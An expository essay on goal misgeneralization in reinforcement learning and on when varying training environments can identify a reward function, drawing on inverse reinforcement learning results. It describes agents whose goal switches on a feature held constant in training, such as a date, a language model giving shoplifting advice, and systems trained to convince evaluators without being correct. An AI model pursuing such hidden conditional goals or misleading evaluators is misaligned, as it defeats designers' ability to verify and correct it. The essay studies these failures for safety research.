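# Goal ambiguities that environment randomization cannot remove

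## How one reward can fit several goals

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. It can happen even when the designers rewarded exactly the right thing, because behaviour that earns the reward in training often serves several goals at once. The usual remedy is to vary the training situations until pursuing the wrong goals no longer earns the reward. How much this can fix is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

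### The mouse and the cheese

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number calculated by a rule the designers wrote. Its policy maps what it observes to what it does (formally, it gives each action a probability in each state). The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and nobody sets its weights by hand.

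In one example, a simulated mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches a piece of cheese and 0 at all other times. Each run through a maze, called an episode, lasts 200 steps. The environment is everything in the example except the reward: the squares and walls, the moves available to the mouse, and the effect of each move. A level is one specific maze with its own walls and starting square.

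To keep the mouse from memorizing a single maze, the designers have a program generate a new level for every episode. Training on many levels from a distribution that the designers choose is called environment randomization, or "domain randomization" in robotics. The distribution's support is the set of levels it can produce, however rarely.

Now suppose the cheese is in the top right corner in every one of these levels. A mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner take the same steps and earn the same reward. We can write the two goals as reward functions, which assign a number to each step. R rewards the first arrival at the cheese, and R′ rewards the first arrival at the corner. The two functions give the same reward at every step of every training level, so adding more levels of this kind would not distinguish them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained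 a mouse this way in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse usually went to the corner.

The corner is only the most visible of several features that never change. All the training takes place before some date, say 1 January 2027. Every episode lasts 200 steps, and no maze is larger than 25 squares on a side. So "reach the cheese until the end of 2026 and the corner from then on" fits the training as well as "reach the cheese" does. The same is true of "reach the cheese if the maze is small" and "reach the cheese in the first 200 steps, then go and sit in the corner". The reward doesn't rule out any of these goals, though they sound contrived and a learning algorithm may be very unlikely to arrive at them.

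When the cheese moves, the mouse will still do something, and what it does depends largely on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour the wrong goal fairly often. A wrong goal may depend on features that a network learns more easily, or it may be achieved more often along the way. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that chance also plays a part, for instance through the random numbers with which a network starts training.

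### Failures of ability, of specification and of goal

Suppose the designers put the cheese in the bottom left corner and the trained mouse never gets there. If it bumps into walls or runs in circles, it has lost its ability to solve mazes. The failure is goal misgeneralization only if the mouse can still solve mazes but pursues the wrong goal, for example by taking the shortest route to the top right corner.

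Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited them in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. In another test, they left its view unchanged but replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed that bot past the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly, although it could observe its own past reward. It earned much less than it would have by standing still or moving at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. The main reason to treat the two failures separately is that a competent system with the wrong goal can reach bad outcomes that an incompetent one rarely would.

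A badly written reward is a different fault from goal misgeneralization. Suppose the designers could not detect eating, so they rewarded the mouse for a strong smell of cheese, and the mouse learned to sit behind a thin wall with the cheese on the other side. It would earn the reward without eating the cheese. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by whether the unwanted behaviour scores well on the reward as written, as it does here, or poorly, as it does under goal misgeneralization. The corner-seeking mouse, for example, gets 0 in the new maze under the same reward it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the same line between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making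 the answers correct more often.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether the feedback was wrong or just fitted more than one goal. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which nevertheless gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such advice when they saw it, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. The mouse example avoids this complication because it assumes that the reward is exactly what the designers want and that they could give it correctly in any maze they built.

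### Reading a goal off behaviour

On Shah and colleagues' account, behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if one can view it as doing that task well there. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system by treating it as though it had aims. The system need not contain a representation of its goal, and saying that the mouse "pursues" the corner implies nothing about inner experience. By this definition, a system can have several goals in one setting, and the mouse has both goals in the training mazes.

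*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's "behavioral objective", the reward function that an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour, from any objective that the system might actually store and use in a search. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, since one can say that it optimizes for behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing goals on the basis of behaviour therefore requires some test of competence to exclude such trivial cases.

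Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization includes a test for whether a policy acts as if it is pursuing a goal. A policy meets the definition if, in an environment that differs from training, it earns low reward and its path looks more like the work of an "agent" than of a "device". An agent is a policy that pursues some reward function, and a device is any policy at all, with no goal assumed. The test starts from a list of candidate reward functions with a prior weight for each. It computes the probability of the observed path for an agent pursuing each reward function, averages over the list, and does the same for a list of devices. If the agents explain the path better, Bayes' rule also gives the relative probability of each candidate goal.

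One test of this used policies of known type in a small grid world with one candidate goal per square. The estimated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably walked to the target's former location, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck once its starting point moved.

The definition has gaps. Langosco and colleagues concede that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down and that the computation becomes unmanageable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward. Shah and colleagues would also require that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Without this condition, the definition would misclassify a mouse that could not see cheese against a new floor colour as having the wrong goal. In simple cases, it is enough to define a goal as a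 reward function that the system's behaviour competently serves. The intended goal is the one the designers want served everywhere. A proxy goal is another reward function that favours nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

A new maze does not automatically separate the two. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a criterion. Write V(π, θ) for the total intended reward that a policy π can expect in a level θ, with later reward counting for somewhat less. The level is a distinguishing level if some policy that is best for the proxy goal has

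V(π, θ) < max V(·, θ) − C,

where the maximum runs over all policies and C is the shortfall one is prepared to tolerate. With C = 0, every other level is useless against the proxy, because each policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Moving the cheese does not always help, then. If it lies halfway along the only route to the corner, the corner-seeking mouse runs over it on the way and collects the full reward.

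### Two conditions for the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough to produce robust abilities, since agents trained without such diversity tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail as soon as anything changes. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not in the new environment. They stress that the two conditions together are not sufficient, because a system may still learn the intended goal. They also call the conditions weak, because almost any realistic task calls for varied training and offers many proxies.

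Randomization helps to meet the first condition. Training in mazes with varied walls enables the mouse to find the corner of a maze it has never seen. A mouse trained in only one maze would be lost in the next and could hardly be said to pursue anything there. Training on more levels therefore improves the abilities the mouse would use to pursue a wrong goal. Whether it also corrects the goal depends on what differs between the levels.

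### The observer and the trainer

The same ambiguity appears when a psychologist watches a mouse and tries to work out what it wants. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are a great many of them, a difficulty Ng and Russell called "degeneracy". For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal.

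*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is harmless: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each state, doesn't change behaviour in any environment. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions agree in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. An observer with enough freedom to choose environments can remove this second kind, which includes the ambiguity between cheese and corner.

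Designers know the reward, because they wrote it, but they do not know which goal the trained policy serves. Hubinger and colleagues describe this problem for systems that search for good actions by some objective of their own. Training selects the network's parameters only by how well the resulting behaviour scores on the reward, whatever objective produced it. In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay makes it possible to tell from the training data that the lamp, not the button, earns the reward. Yet a system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight press the button equally often, so training scores them equally. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, generalizes the point in its "behavioral selection model", in which quite different motivations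 can each lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours.

The two positions also differ in practice, because a psychologist can leave open whether a mouse is seeking the cheese or the corner, while a trainer ends up with a mouse that will act in some way when the cheese moves.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the trainer's problem. It calls two goals goal-environment ambiguous if they have the same best policies in every training distribution. If one of them is the intended goal, an agent that capably pursues the other everywhere will also behave optimally for the intended goal throughout training, so a process that selects only on performance may produce that agent. The agent will then fail in any situation outside training where every best policy for its own goal does very badly by the intended one. The argument shows that such a failure is possible,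 but not how likely it is, because it ignores inductive bias and assumes that training may return any capable agent with a perfect record.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described how an agent's abilities might carry over to new situations while its objective did not. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations. They initially called the problem "objective robustness failure", then adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, who extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Predicting an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history remains an open problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it using agents that look for objects of a given colour and shape in mazes.

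Designers can remove the ambiguity about the corner by putting the cheese somewhere else in some of the training mazes. Once the training distribution can produce levels that distinguish the two goals, a long enough run of random draws will include them, and a policy that ignores the cheese cannot do as well as possible on all of them. The date, the 200 steps and the size of the maze are harder to deal with, since the designers would first have to think of them and then be able to change them. It remains to work out which ambiguities survive however many levels the designers draw.

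## When varying the environment does identify a goal

Varying the environment works best when the observer can build any environment and watch a perfectly rational mouse in each. Amin and Singh proved that this observer can recover the mouse's reward function almost completely, using few environments. Later results require less control over the environment but stronger assumptions about the mouse.

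### What an observer can hope to learn

Suppose there are d states, such as the squares of a maze, and the mouse collects a fixed reward R(s) whenever it arrives in state s. Besides the effects of each action, an environment now includes a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The observer picks an environment, sees which action the mouse takes in every state, and then picks another. In each environment, the mouse maximizes its total discounted reward.

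Every observation narrows down the possible reward functions. Write P_a for the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action a, and P_π for the same matrix when the mouse follows its observed policy π. By Ng and Russell's characterization, π is optimal for R exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix. For each state, the inequality compares what the mouse can expect after its own choice with what it could expect after taking action a once and then returning to π. The observer knows everything here except R. Each environment therefore supplies a set of linear inequalities, and the reward functions that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides. A second environment adds inequalities and may cut the region down.

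Representational ambiguity remains however much we vary the environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions have the same best policies in every environment if and only if they become identical once we rescale them so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. Any other difference between them changes the best policies in some environment, though perhaps not in the ones observed so far.

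No experiment can rule out that a mouse gets the same reward everywhere, because it could then happen to behave like any other mouse. Under Amin and Singh's definition of success, the observer does not have to identify such a mouse.

One of their examples shows how changing the environment removes experimental ambiguity. In a grid with walls, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. This could be because only x is rewarding, or because square y also gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The agent's behaviour in a second layout shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, so the observer learns something about how the two rewards compare.

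### Eleven environments for four states

Amin and Singh's algorithm needs only two actions. For example, suppose there are four states: bare floor, a corner, a bowl of water and some cheese. Their true rewards are 3, 5, 10 and 13, which become 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1 after rescaling. The observer knows none of these numbers and wants to find the rescaled rewards to within 0.01.

The algorithm first looks for the best state. The observer pairs floor with corner and water with cheese. In each state, one action keeps the mouse where it is and the other moves it to the other member of the pair. The mouse settles in whichever of the two is worth more, so this one environment shows that the corner beats the floor and the cheese beats the water. A second environment pairs the two winners and shows that the cheese is best. Since each environment halves the number of candidates, log₂ d environments are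 enough. The same procedure applied to the losers finds the worst state, the floor, in another two environments. (The two searches could share environments, but the total would grow in the same way.)

The algorithm then places every other state between these two extremes. Once the mouse reaches the floor or the cheese, it now stays there permanently. In the corner and at the water, one action keeps it in place, and the other is a gamble that leads to the floor with probability α and to the cheese with probability 1 − α. On the rescaled measure, the gamble is worth 1 − α. If the mouse stays in the corner, the corner is worth at least 1 − α, and if it gambles, at most 1 − α.

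Suppose the observer starts with even odds, so that the gamble is worth 0.5. The mouse gambles in the corner and stays at the water. In the next environment, the gamble is worth 0.25 in the corner and 0.75 at the water, and the mouse takes it in both places. The corner must then be worth between 0 and 0.25, and the water between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further environment halves both intervals. After seven environments, counting the first two, the corner lies between 0.195 and 0.203 and the water between 0.695 and 0.703. Each interval is 1/128 wide, less than 0.01. The procedure has taken 2 + 2 + 7 = 11 environments.

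For d states and precision ε, the number of environments grows at most logarithmically, as O(log(d/ε)), because the searches for all the states run in parallel. A million states at the same precision take 20 + 20 + 7 = 47 environments.

A trainer could need even fewer environments, because she already knows which reward function she wants and only has to check it. In one environment, every state offers a choice between staying put and moving to the cheese. In another, the choice is between staying put and moving to the floor. Two more offer gambles worth slightly less and slightly more than the intended value of each remaining state. If a policy makes the best choice for the intended goal everywhere in these four environments, any other goal for which it is also optimal must nearly match the intended one after rescaling, unless that other goal values all states equally. This holds for any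 number of states. A tiny training set could thus rule out every proxy goal defined over the listed states, provided the designers could build the right environments.

But these environments are very strange. Wherever the cheese is, a single step from the corner has to land the mouse on it with a probability the experimenter has chosen to two or three decimal places. Amin and Singh call this experimenter "omnipotent" and say it is unrealistic to imagine such control.

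### When only some environments can be built

In Amin and Singh's restricted setting, the experimenter has to choose from a given set of environments. For example, a psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make one step carry a mouse from the bottom of the maze to the top. Any ambiguity that remains after she has tried every environment in the set is permanent. If she can try only a few, she needs to choose the informative ones.

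Their greedy algorithm tracks the region of reward functions that fit the observations so far. At each step, it picks the available environment that would remove the most volume from this region in the worst case, then observes the mouse there. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an environment never removes more volume from a region than from a larger region containing it. If the best possible strategy can guarantee removing a certain volume with n environments, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of that volume using at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume. The theorem only compares the algorithm with the best strategy for the given set of environments, so the remaining region may still be large.

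Amin and Singh tested the algorithm on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the other 94 had none. They measured the largest error in any square's inferred reward, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, this error stayed above 5 even for the best combination of maze and inference method they found. With 25 mazes chosen by the greedy algorithm, it fell to 0.27. They also tried two ways of drawing the mazes at random. The better of the two still had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, which the greedy algorithm reached after 16.

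An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller reward, so the observer could have missed a rewarding square. The greedy algorithm seemed to keep improving while the random methods levelled off. Amin and Singh suggest that the random methods may have used up the information in the kinds of maze they typically drew. Both random methods could produce every possible maze, so a much longer run would eventually have included the informative ones. But environment randomization also relies on random draws, and in this experiment, which mazes the distribution could produce mattered less than how often it produced the useful ones.

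In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a system that acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person has a fixed hidden reward function, such as a concern for considerate driving, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car. If the system can choose the tasks, it needs only O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations to learn the hidden rewards to within ε, however many states there are. It does this by raising or lowering the known reward for each state until the person's choice changes.

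Amin and colleagues study a system that doesn't choose its own tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and a person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the proposal falls short by more than ε. With d unknown rewards, they prove that the system makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. But they can't guarantee in general that it will learn the rewards. If the same task keeps coming up, the system can copy the first demonstration forever without learning what the person would want on other tasks. It has identified the rewards only when no possible task could still cause a mistake, and it can't ensure this because it doesn't choose the tasks. Similarly, a mouse with a perfect record in training has stopped making mistakes on the levels its designers happen to sample, but it might still make them on others.

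### Two environments can be enough

In Amin and Singh's setting, each choice shows which of two options is better but not by how much. An agent that acts somewhat randomly gives more away. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy for such an agent takes every action some of the time and better actions more often:

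λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing optimally, and V(s) is the value of being in s. Someone who knows λ and sees how often the agent takes each action can work out exactly how much better one action is than another.

One environment still leaves a great deal open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

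f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

makes the observed policy optimal and has v as its value function. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and T gives their probabilities. An action may be frequent because it pays well at once or because it leads somewhere good, and behaviour in one environment doesn't separate the two. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free.

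A second environment changes where actions lead, and a second discount factor changes how much the future counts, but both leave the immediate rewards the same. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two settings that differ in either way determines the reward function up to a single added constant, provided the settings are "value-distinguishing". This means that any change to the rewards other than adding a constant would change behaviour in at least one of the settings. The scale of the rewards is also determined, because λ is known.

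Their definition of this condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, where T¹_a and T²_a are the transition matrices of the two environments. They then stack the results for all actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns, one for the value of each state in each environment. Adding a constant to the reward never changes the expert's behavior, so the matrix's rank (the number of linearly independent columns) can be at most 2n − 1. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank reaches this maximum.

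The difference between the environments can be small. In one experiment by Rolland and colleagues, on a grid of 100 squares, a move sent the agent to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. This difference was enough to recover the rewards. When the transition probabilities are estimated from data, small errors can change the rank of the matrix, so Rolland and colleagues derive a margin by which the estimated matrix has to pass the rank test.

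They also prove that no number of environments identifies the reward function, even up to a constant, if the state includes an exogenous variable. A variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the agent's actions or anything else in the state. The weather is an example. Adding a separate constant to the rewards for each value of such a variable doesn't change the agent's behaviour. A mouse that gets five extra units of reward whenever it rains acts like one that doesn't, because neither mouse can affect the weather. This is true even if rain makes the floor slippery and some environments are rainier than others.

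This ambiguity may do no harm. Rolland and colleagues placed agents in a grid where wind from one of four directions pushed them an extra step. After observing four agents under different wind patterns, they learned nothing new from a fifth. They never recovered the true rewards, but the rewards they inferred produced the best policy under wind patterns they had not observed. More generally, they prove that rewards inferred from the observed environments are guaranteed to produce an optimal policy in a new one exactly when watching an agent there would narrow down the rewards no further. Otherwise, some reward function fits all the observations but leads to a suboptimal policy in the new environment. The mouse's liking for rain, for example, does no harm unless the mouse is somewhere it can affect the weather.

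Assumptions about the reward function can replace additional environments. Another of their tests modeled a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. The rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, the capital left after wear and tear, and investment), two environments were enough to identify it exactly. An observer who doesn't know which few quantities matter can't rely on this assumption.

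### Four premises

These positive results rest on four premises:

- The goal depends only on the states that the experimenter has listed, or on those states together with the actions taken in them.
- The experimenter can set every dynamic that bears on the goal. (Cao and colleagues need only two settings, but those have to differ in all the ways that matter.)
- The agent behaves optimally in each environment, or departs from optimal behaviour in a known way.
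- The agent has the same goal in each environment.

Errors in behaviour can make the search by gambles very inaccurate. Suppose the mouse stays in the corner by mistake when the observer first offers it even odds. The observer concludes that the corner is worth at least 0.5, spends the other six environments searching the wrong half of the scale, and ends with an estimate just above 0.5, although the true value is 0.2. Cao and colleagues' agents sometimes choose inferior actions, but the rewards and a known λ determine exactly how often. Rolland and colleagues concede that people don't fit this idealized model. They extend their result to a wider family of bonuses for varied behaviour, but leave open whether any of these describes real behaviour better. Trained networks are rarely exactly optimal either, and a small shortfall in performance is compatible with goals that differ slightly from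 the intended one.

Combining observations from several environments makes sense only if the goal stays the same across them. An observer can sometimes tell when the goal changes. In Cao and colleagues' theorem, behaviour in two suitable environments either fixes the reward function up to a constant or fits no reward function, and the second outcome would show that something had changed. But this check can't detect a mouse that has one goal in all the environments the observer has used and a different goal elsewhere.

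The other two premises concern which states are on the list and what the experimenter can do with them. Suppose the mouse's goal may also depend on whether the date is before or after 1 January 2027. Each of the four states then splits in two (for example, "cheese before" and "cheese after"), so the list has eight entries. This adds little work for an omnipotent experimenter. Finding the best and worst states now takes 3 + 3 environments instead of 2 + 2, so the total rises from 11 to 13.

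But some of the comparisons in those 13 environments are between a state before the date and a state after it. These require an action that takes the mouse from the corner in 2027 to the cheese in 2026, and another that takes it back. A psychologist working in 2026 can't build either, and she can't watch the mouse in any of the four later states. Setting the laboratory clock forward would help only if the mouse had no other evidence of the date. She can still learn the rewards of the four earlier states as precisely as she likes, up to scale and an added constant. But any rewards for the four later states would fit all her observations, including rewards that make the corner worth more than the cheese.

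## Why a feature held constant leaves the goal open

A training constant is a feature that has the same value throughout training. For the mouse, one example is "before 1 January 2027", which is true at every step of every episode. However many mazes the designers generate, training can't separate the intended goal from one that matches it only while such a feature keeps its training value.

### A goal that switches with the feature

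Let z be the feature and z₀ its value in training. Let R be the intended reward function, which rewards reaching the cheese, and let R2 be any other reward function. The goal G equals R wherever z = z₀ and R2 everywhere else. G is an environment-conditional goal, which means it equals one reward function in environments that pass some test and another in the rest. If R2 rewards reaching the corner, G is "reach the cheese until the end of 2026 and the corner from then on". R2 could also reward the mouse for staying away from cheese.

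The argument has three premises:

1. At every step of training z = z₀, whatever the mouse does.
2. R and G give the same reward at every step where z = z₀.
3. The designers' goal affects the training process only through the rewards that the mouse receives.

The first two premises imply that every policy earns the same total in training under R as under G, so the two goals rank all policies in the same order. Given the third premise, training would have gone exactly the same way if the designers had wanted G.

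Imagine two designers, one who wants R and one who wants G. Each writes her own reward function, and they start from the same random numbers. Their programs compute the same reward at every step and make the same adjustments to the network, so they end up with identical mice. In January 2027 both mice face a maze with cheese in one place and the corner in another. They do the same thing, and at least one designer doesn't get what she wanted. A training method that reliably satisfies the first designer therefore reliably fails the second. (The third premise would be false if the designers could also read a goal off the network's weights, for example.)

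The first premise needs the words "whatever the mouse does". Suppose the maze has a door to a garden that the trained mouse could use but never does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what various kinds of data reveal about a reward function when the supply of data is infinite. If an optimal agent could visit a place but doesn't, the reward there can't be high enough to make the trip worthwhile. But the rewards for steps that no possible path includes can take any values, and even knowing the exact total reward of every possible path reveals nothing about them. The mouse's behaviour therefore limits how high the garden's value can be, but it doesn't limit the value of anything in 2027, since no path through a 200-step episode in 2026 leads there.

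The feature held constant in training can be a probability, even when every outcome is common. Suppose that throughout training a lever brings cheese half the time and water half the time. The mouse's willingness to press it depends only on the average reward, say 5. Rewards of 10 for getting cheese this way and 0 for water fit that average, and so do 0 for cheese and 10 for water. If the lever later brings cheese nine times out of ten, the average reward for pressing it is 9 if the mouse values the cheese and 1 if it values the water. Other pairs of rewards that average 5 can give any other value. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on where an action leads, and they note that the result relies on that dependence.

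### More levels from the same support

An observer could compare R and G by Bayes' rule:

P(R | data) / P(G | data) = [P(R) / P(G)] × [P(data | R) / P(data | G)].

If the mouse would behave the same way in training with either goal, the last ratio is 1. An observer who starts out thinking R is a thousand times more probable than G will still think so after a million levels. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the general point that if two reward functions give the data the same distribution, no estimator based on those data can distinguish them.

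Suppose instead that the cheese has moved, and that in such levels a corner-seeking mouse would run into it one time in ten, while a cheese-seeking mouse always finds it. Each time the mouse gets the cheese, the odds of "cheese" over "corner" rise tenfold, so three successes raise them a thousandfold.

In *ExpEvolve*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result, with a lower bound on the loss, for a different kind of search, in which AI agents write programs to solve a scientific problem and use the programs' scores to write better ones. Suppose the score depends on one of two features, and the two agree in every program the agent tries. The agent then sees the same scores whichever feature matters, so it chooses its final program in the same way in both cases. Suppose also that the best program differs between the two cases, and that each beats every other program in its case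 by at least Δ. The agent's expected shortfalls in the two cases then add up to at least Δ, so at least one of them is Δ/2 or more, however many programs it tries. Chen and colleagues add that a search can produce this situation by itself, because as it concentrates on programs that resemble its best ones so far, the features they share stop varying.

How much more training helps depends on which levels the training distribution can produce. The easiest case is when it can produce levels that distinguish between the possible goals, but the designers have drawn too few levels to include one. If the cheese lies outside the corner in one out of 10,000 levels, a run of 1,000 levels has about a 90% chance of including no such level. With 100,000 levels, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

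Training on a few distinguishing levels may still not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training in which distinguishing levels make up a share α of the distribution and the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere falls short of the best average reward by at most α, since it loses nothing in the other levels. Training that stops at any policy within ε of the best average can therefore return this one whenever α ≤ ε.

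For a training constant, α is 0. The condition then holds even when ε is 0, so a perfect optimizer with an endless supply of levels could still return a policy with the wrong goal. For example, the designers may draw from infinitely many mazes with different walls, but every maze has a date before 2027. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) similarly shows that when teaching an agent a reward function, unlimited feedback in one environment may leave the reward function ambiguous in another. The choice of environment also matters. In the paper's example, every reward function that fits the best behaviour in the first environment also fits it in the second, but some that fit in the second do not fit in the first.

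The designers are best placed when the number of levels is finite and training can produce all of them. Write Λ(θ) for the probability of level θ. The regret of a policy π in a level is the reward it loses there compared with the best policy for that level. Its average regret is

Σ Λ(θ) × regret(π, θ),

where the sum runs over all levels. Regret is never negative. If every level has positive probability and the average is zero, the regret must therefore be zero in each level separately. This assumes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, that the policy can observe which level it is in. A policy with the best possible average then serves the intended goal everywhere in the space, and any remaining ambiguity about its goal is harmless there.

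The guarantee weakens quickly for policies that are only nearly optimal. An average regret of ε allows a regret of up to ε/Λ(θ) in a single level θ. With a million equally likely levels, a policy within a millionth of the best average could lose all the reward in one of them. A finite space may also be far too large to cover. A 25-by-25 maze in which each square can be wall or floor has 2⁶²⁵ possible layouts, or about 10¹⁸⁸. The support is also full only relative to the levels the designers have listed, so a complete list of mazes in 2026 would still leave out every maze in 2027.

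### What "may" means in the impossibility lemma

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the negative argument as a lemma about training strategies. It represents an environment as a diagram of variables and their causes, along with the distributions available for training. An agent is a rule that assigns a policy to every distribution, including those outside training. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if the policy it assigns to each one is optimal for that distribution.

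Let U be the training objective, Ũ another goal, and S the set of training distributions. The lemma requires U and Ũ to be goal-environment ambiguous, which means that they have the same best policies for every distribution in S. R and G meet a stronger condition, because they agree on every reward in training.

The lemma also requires Ũ to diverge substantially from U, meaning that in some distribution outside S, every policy that is optimal for Ũ must score very badly under U. An R2 that is zero everywhere fails this condition, because the mouse is then indifferent to everything from 2027 on, and walking to the cheese is still one of its best policies. If R2 rewards the corner, the condition holds in mazes where the cheese is well off the mouse's route.

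By Lemma 1, if a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on S, and the environment is ambiguous between U and some substantially divergent Ũ, then the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is robustly capable on S.

In an appendix, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains "may output" as what may happen "for all the developers know". The lemma is therefore about what developers can rule out, and it gives the bad agent no probability. Suppose they somehow knew that their algorithm never arrives at goals that depend on the date. The lemma would no longer apply to date-dependent goals, although not a single training level had changed. A training run returns one network, and its designers may have good reasons to expect some networks more than others. (The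 lemma's main use in the paper is to show that a system trained on a human evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator's verdicts.)

### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

An observer may be unable to predict an agent even if she knows what it wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to do well. The patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways nobody records. Blood pressure takes the value 0 or 1. The system has learned exactly how each treatment affects blood pressure and health in the training population. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at 1.

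The table gives two models of the world that the system might have learned. Each entry lists the treatments that lead to a good outcome.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Training, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | A and B | A and B | A and B |
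| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |

The two models make the same predictions about everything in training. But with the drug, the first model predicts that treatment B helps four of the five types and treatment A helps one, while the second predicts that A helps four and B helps two. A system with the first model will choose B and a system with the second will choose A, though both have the same goal.

The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. The training data don't determine what happens to the other three types when the drug changes their blood pressure. The observer can therefore infer only that B will help between 40% and 100% of patients, and A between 20% and 80%. At worst, B's success rate is 40 percentage points below A's, and A's is 80 points below B's. Since neither treatment is certain to beat the other, she can't rule out either choice.

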